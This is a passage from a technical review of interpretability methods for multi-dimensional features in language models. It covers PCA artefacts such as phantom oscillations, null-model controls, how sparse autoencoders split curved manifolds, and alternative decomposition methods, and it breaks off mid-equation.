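The calculation for the seasons used only the pattern of similarities between them, so any data in which similarity depends on the interval should give similar components. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) showed the same effect in physics models of particles on a regular grid, where the principal components correspond to waves across the grid.

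A random walk is an extreme case. It starts at one point and takes each step in a random direction, so it has no plan and no cycle. Two positions close in time are similar only because they share most of their steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the kth principal component of a long walk in very many dimensions follows

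cos(πkt / n)

where t is the current step and n is the total number of steps. The component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which is 61 per cent for the first component, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. A researcher who found 76 per cent of the variance in two components would normally take that as a sign of simple structure, but here it comes from accumulated noise.

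The first component moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly the predicted curves. Plots of how a network's weights change during training often show similar arcs. When they trained the image classifier ResNet-50, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

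The warning applies directly to activations. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a token's activations can behave like a random walk from one layer to the next. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes plots of this kind in which people had found one behaviour that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. A random walk would show both. A commenter on the post objects that such a curve can still be informative, because its turning point sometimes coincides with the middle of a real development. That is reasonable, but showing that the turning point matters requires a separate measurement.

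Biologists call the arch the horseshoe effect. It appears when samples lie along a gradient and each mainly resembles its neighbours. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reports wave-shaped first and second components in a mathematical model, in simulated data and in gene activity from human embryo cells. The order of samples along the arch may well be real, but it is a mistake to treat the second component as another biological process or, when the samples are a language model's representations of years, as a feature for being near the middle of the century.

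Even a single bump can produce waves if its timing varies. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example with neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each at its own strength aᵢ. If they respond at exactly the same time, one component describes them all. If neuron i is early by a small amount τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

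where z′ is the slope of the signal. The slope is positive as the bump rises and negative as it falls, so PCA finds a second component that goes up and then down. Larger shifts add further components with more turns. None of the neurons oscillates.

Shinn named these patterns "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper on PCA. In their commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording stress that PCA depends only on certain statistics of the data. They illustrate this with three data sets with identical principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Smoothness in time or space is nearly universal, so wave-shaped components are too.

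### Shapes that come free with few points and many dimensions

Other structure follows from the number of points alone. Seven points always fit in a flat space of six dimensions, just as three points always fit in a plane, so six components capture 100 per cent of the variance among seven weekday averages in any model, even an untrained one. Seven random averages in a high-dimensional space would be nearly equidistant, with their variance spread almost evenly over six components and about a third of it in the top two. That third, rather than 2 out of 768 dimensions, is the right baseline for the plane of a claimed weekday circle. By contrast, the 150 character-count averages in Claude 3.5 Haiku could have filled 149 dimensions, so finding 95 per cent of their variance in six is informative.

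Supervised methods have even more freedom. If the averages for the seven days span six dimensions, some linear map sends them to any seven points in a plane. A probe fitted to those averages could therefore place the days on a perfect circle in the order of the week or in alphabetical order. A good fit is not evidence of a circle in the network until someone tests the probe on data not used to fit it.

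A dispute over categories depends on similar facts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. They represented each such concept as a vector and a set of alternatives as a polytope, the general term for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. For example, the vectors for mammal, bird and fish would be the corners of a triangle. They also derived that the vector for a broad concept, such as animal, is perpendicular to the vector from it to a narrower one, such as mammal. They reported that measurements on Gemma and LLaMA-3 agreed with the theory.

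Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same polytopes and right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't, and that random data give similar results. They call the findings trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. For polytopes, this is because any three points not on a line form a triangle, and any four not in a plane form a tetrahedron.

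A simplified case shows how the right angles can arise. Suppose 100 animal words have vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Let the animal vector be the average of all 100 and the mammal vector the average of 20 of them. The dot product of the animal vector with itself is 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01. Its dot product with the mammal vector is 20 × (1/100) × (1/20), which is also 0.01, so the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. The same result holds for any 20 of the words, including 20 chosen at random.

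Golechha and colleagues also object that the method covers only concepts that single output tokens can distinguish. It is unclear how it could apply to truthfulness or sycophancy. Triangles and right angles are evidence that models represent hierarchies only if real categories produce them more clearly than arbitrary groups of words do. The critique does not show that models fail to represent hierarchies.

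### Choosing data to compare with

The general remedy is to run the same analysis on data that lack the structure in question (a null model) and see whether the result changes. What this comparison shows depends largely on which other properties of the original data the null data keep.

Shuffling the labels reassigns the names but leaves every activation unchanged. This suits the weekday circle because the irreducibility test ignores the order of the days. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random assignment has a one in 360 chance of giving the right order. For twelve months the chance is about one in 20 million. Correct order around a ring is strong evidence that the arrangement relates to the calendar, but the model may not use that arrangement.

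Zeng and Wang (2026) used a related comparison in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. Their models had to notice when the rules of a simple game had reversed. They averaged the activations for eight combinations of context, response and outcome, then scored all 35 ways of splitting the eight into two groups of four. Only four splits corresponded to variables they had singled out, such as the current context. The other 31 indicate how high a split with no obvious meaning can score in the same geometry.

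Another control shuffles the values of each coordinate of the activations across the inputs, independently of the other coordinates. Each coordinate keeps its spread but loses its correlations with the rest. If the real data's first eigenvalues are no larger than those of the shuffled data, there is no shared structure to interpret. A reader of *The purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test of eigenvalues like this one and remarks that such tests do not seem common in interpretability.

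Neither kind of shuffling protects against phantom oscillations, because both destroy the smoothness of the data. A random walk is much smoother than its shuffled copies, so it would easily pass both tests, with its steps in perfect order and 61 per cent of its variance in one component. The real data should instead be compared with random data that is equally smooth. One could simulate walks of the same length, or random curves in which the similarity between points falls with the interval between them at the observed rate, and run PCA on each. If the simulated plots show the same arch with similar variances, smoothness is a sufficient explanation.

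This stricter control has to fit the claim being tested. Random data with the same cyclic similarities as the months would also form a circle. This would show that the circle of months contains nothing beyond a smooth cyclic order, but the circle would still be real, and for months that order is the interesting part. Reproducing the pattern from smooth noise would, however, defeat a claim that the third component is a separate feature or that activations rotate from layer to layer.

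### A helix that smoothness does not explain

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) addressed the objection in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds them together, from their proton and neutron numbers. The data covered 3,363 nuclei. The networks learned a vector for each number, and in the top three principal components these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along it. Neighbouring nuclei have similar properties, so one would expect phantom waves in this kind of data.

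Kitouni and colleagues described the artefact as a series of components that each have a single frequency, with lower frequencies accounting for more variance. They gave two reasons for thinking that their own components were more than an artefact. When they kept only the first few components and set the rest to zero, the network's predictions stayed nearly as good. The plots also had details that smooth noise would not produce, including a split between even and odd proton numbers.

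The good predictions are weaker evidence than the split between even and odd. They show that the network relies on the subspace, but it could rely on a smooth ordering without the separate waves meaning anything. The even-odd split is much harder to attribute to smoothness. A pattern that alternates at every step has the highest possible frequency, and smooth data give it the least variance, as with the eigenvalue of 0.2 for the alternating seasons, yet here it appeared in the top two components. The split also has a known physical counterpart, since the standard formula for binding energy includes a term for the pairing of protons and of neutrons. However, Kitouni and colleagues judged the difference from noise by looking at the plots, when they could have measured it against simulated vectors of equal smoothness.

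They also stretched the helix along its axis, which shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, similar to the formula's term for the volume of the nucleus. Widening the helix sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, which they tentatively linked to the term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons. If the helix came only from the way PCA handles smooth data, there would be no reason to expect its length and radius to have such different effects.

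## What happens to a multi-dimensional feature inside a sparse autoencoder?

Each dictionary element of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a single direction, so no one element can represent a whole circle. An SAE can reconstruct a circle from several elements, but its training favours using many, each active on a short arc. Even if the reconstruction is accurate, anyone who examines the elements one at a time sees only fragments of the feature.

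### Why a sparsity penalty leads to many elements

An SAE calculates a strength for each element, sets negative strengths to zero and adds up the elements in proportion to their strengths. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The penalty grows with the number of active elements or with their total strength, and λ sets its weight.

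Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the loss is the reconstruction error plus 0.1 for each active element. Two perpendicular elements span the plane, but they can reconstruct only a quarter of the circle because their strengths can't be negative. Four elements, one for each end of the two axes, reconstruct every point exactly, but almost every point needs two of them, so the average loss is 0.20. With eight evenly spaced elements, an SAE could use only the nearest one for each point, which gives an average error of 0.05 and an average loss of 0.15. With 24 elements, the average loss falls to 0.11.

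Michaud and colleagues saw this when they trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The elements divided the circle into arcs, and adding more elements kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the image classifier InceptionV1, which represents the orientation of curved lines as a position around a loop. Each SAE element responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together the elements cover most of the loop.

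### Finding the pieces by their similar directions

Engels and colleagues based their search for multi-dimensional features on this crowding. If many elements cover one circle, neighbouring elements should point in similar directions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of elements, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Link the pairs above a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. Engels and colleagues also used spectral clustering, a standard way to divide such a network into groups.
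2. Run the SAE on many activations, set every element outside one cluster to zero, and add up the rest. This gives the cluster's contribution to each activation. Skip any activation on which the whole cluster is inactive.
3. Run PCA on these contributions, then inspect the plots by eye or score them with the separability and mixture indices.

If eight elements are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.5 links all eight into one cluster, even though opposite elements have a similarity of −1. Two perpendicular elements can span the same plane, but their similarity is 0, so they would end up in different clusters. The method therefore fails if the SAE has found the most compact description of the plane.

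Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in a cluster of SAE features and checked that the cluster's plane matters to Mistral 7B. At layer 8, they replaced a weekday's position in that plane with another day's. The answer for the new day then scored 2.01 points higher on average than the original answer, compared with 2.58 points higher for a plane fitted directly to labelled weekdays. When they repeated the test at layer 6 with each layer-8 plane, the new answer still scored 2.32 points higher with the cluster's plane, but the two answers scored the same with the fitted plane. The SAE's plane therefore seems less specific to one layer.

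### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold.

In capture, the SAE uses the same small group of elements for every point on the manifold, and together these elements span the manifold's subspace. Only their values change from point to point, as latitude and longitude do on a map. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* notes that these coordinates are not the most natural ones, because their axes are straight and the manifold is curved.

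In shattering, each element covers its own stretch of the manifold, and only the element nearest to the input's position is active. A longer curve therefore takes more elements to cover, even if its dimension stays the same.

In dilution, several SAE elements are active at each point along the feature, and the active group changes gradually from one point to the next. The total number of elements is often about ten times the dimension of the subspace. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. All three arrangements can have a low reconstruction error, so you can't tell from the error alone which one an SAE has learned.

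They also prove a theorem about when capture occurs. It has three conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension k, and some k elements of the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
- No two elements in the dictionary have a similarity above μ, where μ is less than 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most some small λ.

The k elements alone then reconstruct every point with an error of the same order as λ. The limit on similarity is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that needs six dimensions.

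These conditions are demanding. The proof assumes an idealised encoder that picks elements one at a time, each time choosing the best match for what is still unexplained, whereas a real SAE calculates all strengths in a single step. The limit on similarity also rules out tiling, since neighbouring weekdays on an ideal circle have a similarity of 0.62. It even rules out some compact solutions. Without negative strengths, an SAE needs at least three elements in the plane to cover a circle centred on zero, and among any three lines in a plane, two meet at 60 degrees or less, which is a similarity of at least 0.5 if one ignores the sign. The theorem shows that a dictionary with the right elements can capture a manifold, but gives no reason to expect training to produce such a dictionary.

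### A test with known shapes

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, for 48 instances in total. They scaled all instances to the same typical size, so that large ones would not dominate training, and placed each at a random orientation in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen instances, plus a small amount of noise.

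Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 elements on two million of these points. They used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest elements for each input, and varied that number from 3 to 25. For each instance, they then picked the few elements whose directions best explained it, discarded the rest and measured how well the reconstruction matched the instance's true contribution. An SAE that captured the shape would reach an R² near 1 with as many elements as the shape has dimensions.

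With very few active elements, unrelated shapes shared elements and broke into pieces. With a moderate number, a compact group of elements spanned each shape, and a large number led to dilution. The best number depended on the measure. R² peaked at about 4 active elements, but the statistical grouping described below separated the shapes most cleanly at about 8 to 16. Four random instances need 10.5 coordinates on average, so even at the peak of 4, the SAE must have fallen well short of capturing the shapes exactly.

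The test is also easier than a real model because the 48 instances need 126 dimensions in total, slightly fewer than the 128 available, so the data involve no superposition in the sense Bhalla and colleagues define. Even so, SAEs do poorly on such data. In a similar test by Fel and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered the known features with an average R² of 0.53, when the best attainable was 0.99.

### Five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B

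Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 elements. The five designs differ mainly in how they limit activity:

| Design | How it limits activity |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total strength of the active elements |
| JumpReLU | Sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero |
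| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of elements for each input |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the average number over a batch of inputs |
| Matryoshka | Nests smaller dictionaries in larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the input |

They measured how well a limited number of SAE elements could reconstruct the manifolds for concepts such as days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. Averaged over concepts and SAE designs, the explained variance kept rising with the number of elements and levelled off only when that number was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. The average does not show whether some designs come closer to capture than others.

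The elements for years show dilution in practice. Some follow the last digit and activate every ten years, while others follow the decade, so a year's position depends on a combination of both. Each element's strength rises and falls smoothly, much like the response of a neuron tuned to one direction of movement. Ten elements for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap in a similar way. For weekdays, each day has its own region in the space of the top three principal components. TopK SAEs divide that space by angle, while standard SAEs divide it with something closer to straight cuts.

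### Grouping elements by when they are active

If many elements share a manifold, someone has to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. They record only whether each element is active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fit

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of elements. The number hᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether elements i and j are active together more or less often than expected once the states of all other elements are known. It is zero if they are then independent. This helps to separate direct links from indirect ones, such as two elements that often occur together only because both go with a third.

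If two elements are each active on 10 per cent of inputs and are independent, both are active on 1 per cent of inputs and J is 0. With the same individual rates, J is about 1.3 if both are active on 8 per cent of inputs, and about −0.6 if both are active on only 0.1 per cent.

Two elements that belong to the same manifold can have a positive or negative coupling. Under capture, the elements are active together on every point, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering, an element for Monday and one for Thursday are not active together, so their coupling is negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ignore the sign, group elements that are strongly coupled, and check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation within each group.

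Mutual exclusion is hard to measure for rare elements. If two elements are each active on one token in a thousand, they coincide by chance only once in a million tokens, so it takes a lot of text to show that they coincide less often than that.

Cosine similarity can miss perpendicular elements that together capture a subspace. It can also miss elements on distant parts of a tiled manifold, which may point in quite different directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two elements can have the same direction and never be active together, or be perpendicular and always be active together, even when the SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly.

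Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the top three elements for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures). Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one element is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation of strengths failed to separate them. The test covered only nine elements, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort over the simpler measure. It also doesn't contradict the success Engels and colleagues had with cosine similarity, which can still find a circle if its elements are close enough together.

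Once a group of elements is known, it is most useful for choosing a subspace. Bhalla and colleagues got the clearest picture of the days and colours by projecting the original activations onto the subspace the group spans. Plots of the elements' strengths or of the group's partial reconstructions were less faithful.

They then ran the full search on a BatchTopK SAE without telling it which manifolds to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a group they had not identified before, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this as evidence that the method can generate hypotheses, but call such analysis "a workaround, not a solution". The method's main weakness is that many elements respond to several things at once, which blurs the couplings. The groups are also least distinct in the dilution regime, which is where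 they place current SAEs.

An outside test supports their caution. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), Jerpelea and Ananthram trained an SAE on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. Single elements recovered the features with an average R² of 0.36, and two methods of grouping elements by their activity raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When the features tended to occur together, the same methods reached only 0.41 and 0.59, because they merged elements from different features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs trained on vision models, "without great success".

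### Do manifolds use up the capacity of larger SAEs?

If extra elements on a common manifold keep lowering the loss, a larger SAE may add them there instead of learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues analysed this with a simple model. They assumed that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n elements reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of elements, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

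N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many elements finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million elements found just 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 elements. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would for a feature of varying strength, the loss levelled off at roughly two elements per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and the best argument that the problem is not serious.

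A probable reason is that a fixed threshold can't restrict an element to a narrow arc at every strength. A threshold low enough to admit weak points also admits strong points from a much wider arc. TopK SAEs instead rank the elements against one another, and scaling up an activation barely changes that ranking. Michaud and colleagues tested only threshold-based designs, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

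They also looked for crowding in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Few elements had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined more closely, none of those neighbours was ever active. This makes it unlikely that thousands of elements crowd onto a single low-dimensional curve. It does not rule out ordinary tiling, because even 24 elements spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of just under 0.97 with their neighbours.

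### Can tiling explain the known troubles of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain three common complaints about SAEs, but they have tested only one of these explanations, and only partly.

SAEs trained on the same data often learn different elements. Tiling would explain this because many tilings are equally good. For example, rotating a ring of eight elements by ten degrees changes every element but not the loss on an evenly filled circle. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the elements' directions and their activity on random text matched poorly, but their activity on inputs from a specific manifold matched well. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that manifolds cause the mismatch elsewhere in the dictionary. A stronger test would be to check whether elements on continuous curves vary more between training runs than elements for isolated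 concepts.

Steering with single elements is often weak or unreliable. A proposed explanation, still unconfirmed, is that if an element covers only one patch of a curved manifold, adding more of it pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues changed Llama's output smoothly by moving activations between the averages for neighbouring values, but they did not compare this with steering by single elements.

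Two other papers offer indirect evidence for thinking of elements in groups, though neither tested whether the groups form manifolds. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues measured how strongly they had to push elements related to refusal before a model refused 10 percentage points more requests. Elements with many close neighbours generally needed a smaller push, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the clearest case, Gemma 2 9B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one element also activates similar neighbours. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that elements with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests including them when choosing what to steer.

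Automatic labels can also mislead. Researchers often have a language model describe an element from the texts that activate it most strongly. An element active on 1907, 1917 and 1927 might get the label "years ending in 7", which is accurate but doesn't show that the element helps locate a year on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a label for a single element may even describe a meaning that isn't there. They did not test this, but one could do so by comparing labels for single elements with labels for whole groups.

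## Which methods take subspaces, regions or curves as their basic unit?

An SAE tends to break a curved feature into pieces, and researchers must then work out which pieces belong together. Several newer methods use larger units from the start. Some need no labels and describe activations with blocks of directions, local regions, quadratic functions or perpendicular subspaces. Others start from a variable the researcher knows, such as the date in a sentence, and look for the shape that represents it.

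### Blocks of directions

A block-sparse featurizer is an SAE whose dictionary elements come in small groups called blocks. According to Jerpelea and Ananthram, this works if each activation is a sum of a few concepts, each with a small subspace, which is essentially the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. For each input, the featurizer keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error. A circle uses one block at every point, so dividing it into arcs no longer makes the representation sparser. The coordinates can also be negative, so two directions are enough for the whole circle.

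Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that, for InceptionV1, a single block held the whole loop of curve orientations that an SAE splits into arcs. Within the block, one component repeated every 360 degrees, another every 180 degrees, and others at shorter intervals. Any smooth cyclic feature can produce such waves, so their presence alone is weak evidence. The 180-degree wave has some independent support, because earlier researchers had seen neurons that respond twice per full rotation.

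Blocks can also be used to estimate how many dimensions concepts use. Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of each block, which is its total variation divided by the variation along its strongest direction. An evenly filled circle has a stable rank of 2. In the vision model DINOv3, each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but stable rank averaged about three across 32,000 concepts and rarely exceeded four. Stable rank is low when one direction dominates, so three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give only 1.5. It can also be high because a block has merged several related one-dimensional features, so it can't show by itself that most visual concepts are multi-dimensional.

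The researcher has to choose how large the blocks are and how many can be active at once. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out another weakness: training may not gather a whole concept into one block, even when the block has room for it.

### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides activation space into regions and gives each one a centre and a few directions of its own. An activation in region k is

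x = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + ε

where μₖ is the centre, Wₖ holds the region's directions, zₖ gives the position along them, and ε is noise. Each region is a Gaussian cloud. Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model returns the probability that it belongs to each region and its coordinates there.

Shafran and colleagues had to set the number of regions and directions in advance. They trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each region with ten directions. Each model was trained on 100 million activations from a single layer of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions were broad, such as one for genres of fiction. Moving along one of its directions made words such as "fantasy" and "tale" more likely, and moving along another did the same for "sitcom" and "television". Other regions were narrow, such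 as one for the word "National", with directions that separated sports leagues from political committees.

Rotating the ten directions of a region leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so the individual directions are as arbitrary as the two axes of the weekday circle, and only the subspace they span is well defined. Shafran and colleagues say this, although they label individual directions in part of their analysis.

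The comparison with SAEs used the share of each reconstruction that came from parts that made sense in context, with the parts weighted by their length. The mixture scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the mixture, because graduate students judged whether a position within a region matched that of similar texts, whereas a language model compared SAE elements with ready-made descriptions, which may be poor even when the element is meaningful.

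A more informative test, run on two benchmarks, checks whether patching the parts of an activation assigned to one variable changes the model's answer accordingly. In Gemma, when the variable was an entity's continent, the mixture scored 85.7, against 71.7 for SAEs and 84.2 for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from labelled examples. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the mixture scored 80.2, well below DAS at 92.0. In Llama, it scored 70.5 on that task, below even PCA at 74.3. The test isn't fully label-free, since Shafran and colleagues used labelled data to choose which centres and directions to patch.

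Repeating the test in Gemma with the centres alone hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. The region an activation belongs to can therefore be enough to identify some variables, while others depend on the activation's position within the region.

A curved concept often extends over several regions. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and found that 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of them. Someone still has to join these regions up, much as with the elements of an SAE. If a whole circle falls within one region, the model fits a Gaussian to it, and that fit can't be used to tell a ring from a filled disc.

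The method also fits superposition less naturally than a sum does. Suppose a text can mention any of seven weekdays and, independently, be in any of twelve languages. A sum can cover every case with 19 terms, but giving each combination its own region would take 84 regions. The local directions can represent some of these differences, but ten of them are too few if many concepts vary at once.

### Quadratic units

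A bilinear autoencoder replaces the straight lines of an SAE with quadratic functions. For Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the value of one unit is

z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where each v is a direction and each λ is a positive or negative weight. For the ideal weekday circle, let v₁ and v₂ be the two axes of its plane, with both weights equal to 1. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), gives 0.62² + 0.78², which is 1 apart from rounding, and so does every other day. One unit can therefore indicate that a weekday is present, and the plane spanned by its directions shows which day it is. If the second weight were −1, the unit would instead respond positively to the first direction and negatively to the second.

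The autoencoder reconstructs the table of products of every pair of entries in the activation, rather than the activation itself. For GPT-2 small, this table would have 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, but Dooms and colleagues calculate the error without writing the table out. They also add a penalty that encourages each unit to keep nearly the same value on most inputs and depart from it on a few.

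*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives one reason to choose quadratic functions. Its theorem places two conditions on a family of simple readouts: the family as a whole must stay the same when the activation space is stretched, rotated or shifted, and a fixed number of coefficients must describe every member. Only polynomials up to some maximum degree meet both conditions. Linear readouts have degree 1, so quadratic ones come next. The theorem is about which readouts are convenient, and does not show that networks store concepts in quadratic form.

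Dooms and colleagues compared three types of unit on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Atomic units have a single squared direction, composite units combine a few directions from a shared list, and fully quadratic units have no such limit. Reconstruction error was lowest for fully quadratic units and highest for atomic ones. This is weak evidence of curved features, because atomic units are a special case of composite units, which are a special case of fully quadratic ones, and the extra freedom alone could account for the improvement.

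Most composite units were well described by five dimensions or fewer, which fits the idea of compact features, but this was partly because Dooms and colleagues allowed only 0.1 per cent of the possible links between units and directions. Without that limit, most units used all the available dimensions. The plots are more persuasive for some units than others. One unit arranged uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, but others combined unrelated directions.

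They also proved that squared units respond to far fewer random inputs than linear ones. With a threshold of 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions, squared units respond about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often. This ratio overstates the advantage of squaring, because a square above 0.5 requires a projection above 0.71 in absolute value. A linear unit with a threshold of 0.71 would be at least as selective.

Between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the penalty, 15 to 50 per cent of the individual units' content matched, while the subspaces the units covered together matched at above 90 per cent for similar penalties. The overall subspace is therefore much more reproducible than its division into units, although a researcher would interpret the units.

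A squared unit can't distinguish x from −x. This helps if a network uses opposite ends of one line for unrelated features that never occur together and the researcher wants to study them as a pair. But it also hides differences such as positive versus negative sentiment, which can then be recovered only from the original activations. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions for future work, so it is unclear whether the model uses the shapes they found.

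### A partition of the whole space

Blocks and quadratic units can overlap, so they can far outnumber the dimensions of an activation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces whose dimensions add up to the total.

Huang and Hahn start from the idea that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". They trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group. The network placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, and superposition occurred only within the groups.

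To find such groups in a real model, their method rotates the activation space, cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, and measures how far each activation is from its nearest neighbour within each block. It then adjusts the rotation to make these distances as small as possible.

A three-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose one group has three features along different lines in a horizontal plane, the other has two features on the vertical axis, and each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. If the cut separates the plane from the vertical axis, the points in the plane fall on three lines and have close neighbours. A cut that combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis mixes the groups, so the points spread over an area and their neighbours are further away. More generally, lower neighbour distances mean that the subspaces share less information, which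 is close to the independence that defines a separable feature.

The method also determines the size of each subspace. It starts with equal-sized blocks and merges two of them when their mutual information, divided by their combined dimension, stays above a threshold the researcher chooses.

Huang and Hahn tested their partition on five pieces of information whose role in GPT-2 small was already known, such as the previous word or the subject of a sentence. They patched one subspace at a time and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect on the output and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE elements and 0.21 for a random partition. These averages include two versions of the score that adjust for the size or variance of a subspace. On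 the unadjusted score, the SAE clusters did better in two of the five tests. They reported results for the best settings they had tried on these tests, so the advantage may be smaller on new tasks.

They found related subspaces in larger models. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a text wrongly stating that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete a sentence about the prize. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace removed the influence of the model's stored knowledge about Planck, so it always answered "Literature". Patching a different subspace, with 64 dimensions, mainly affected the model's ability to copy from the text.

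The method's main limitation is the size of its units. Huang and Hahn started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so GPT-2 small could have at most 24 of them. These may suit broad variables such as "previous word", but a two-dimensional weekday circle would be a small part of a block. The blocks must also be perpendicular, which rules out superposition between them. If two variables overlap slightly, the method has to merge or divide them imperfectly.

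### Scoring rival shapes for a known variable

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling starts from the other end. The researcher supplies activations with known values, such as dates, and several possible shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each shape by the distances it implies between values. The method then learns a linear projection W that minimises

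L = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

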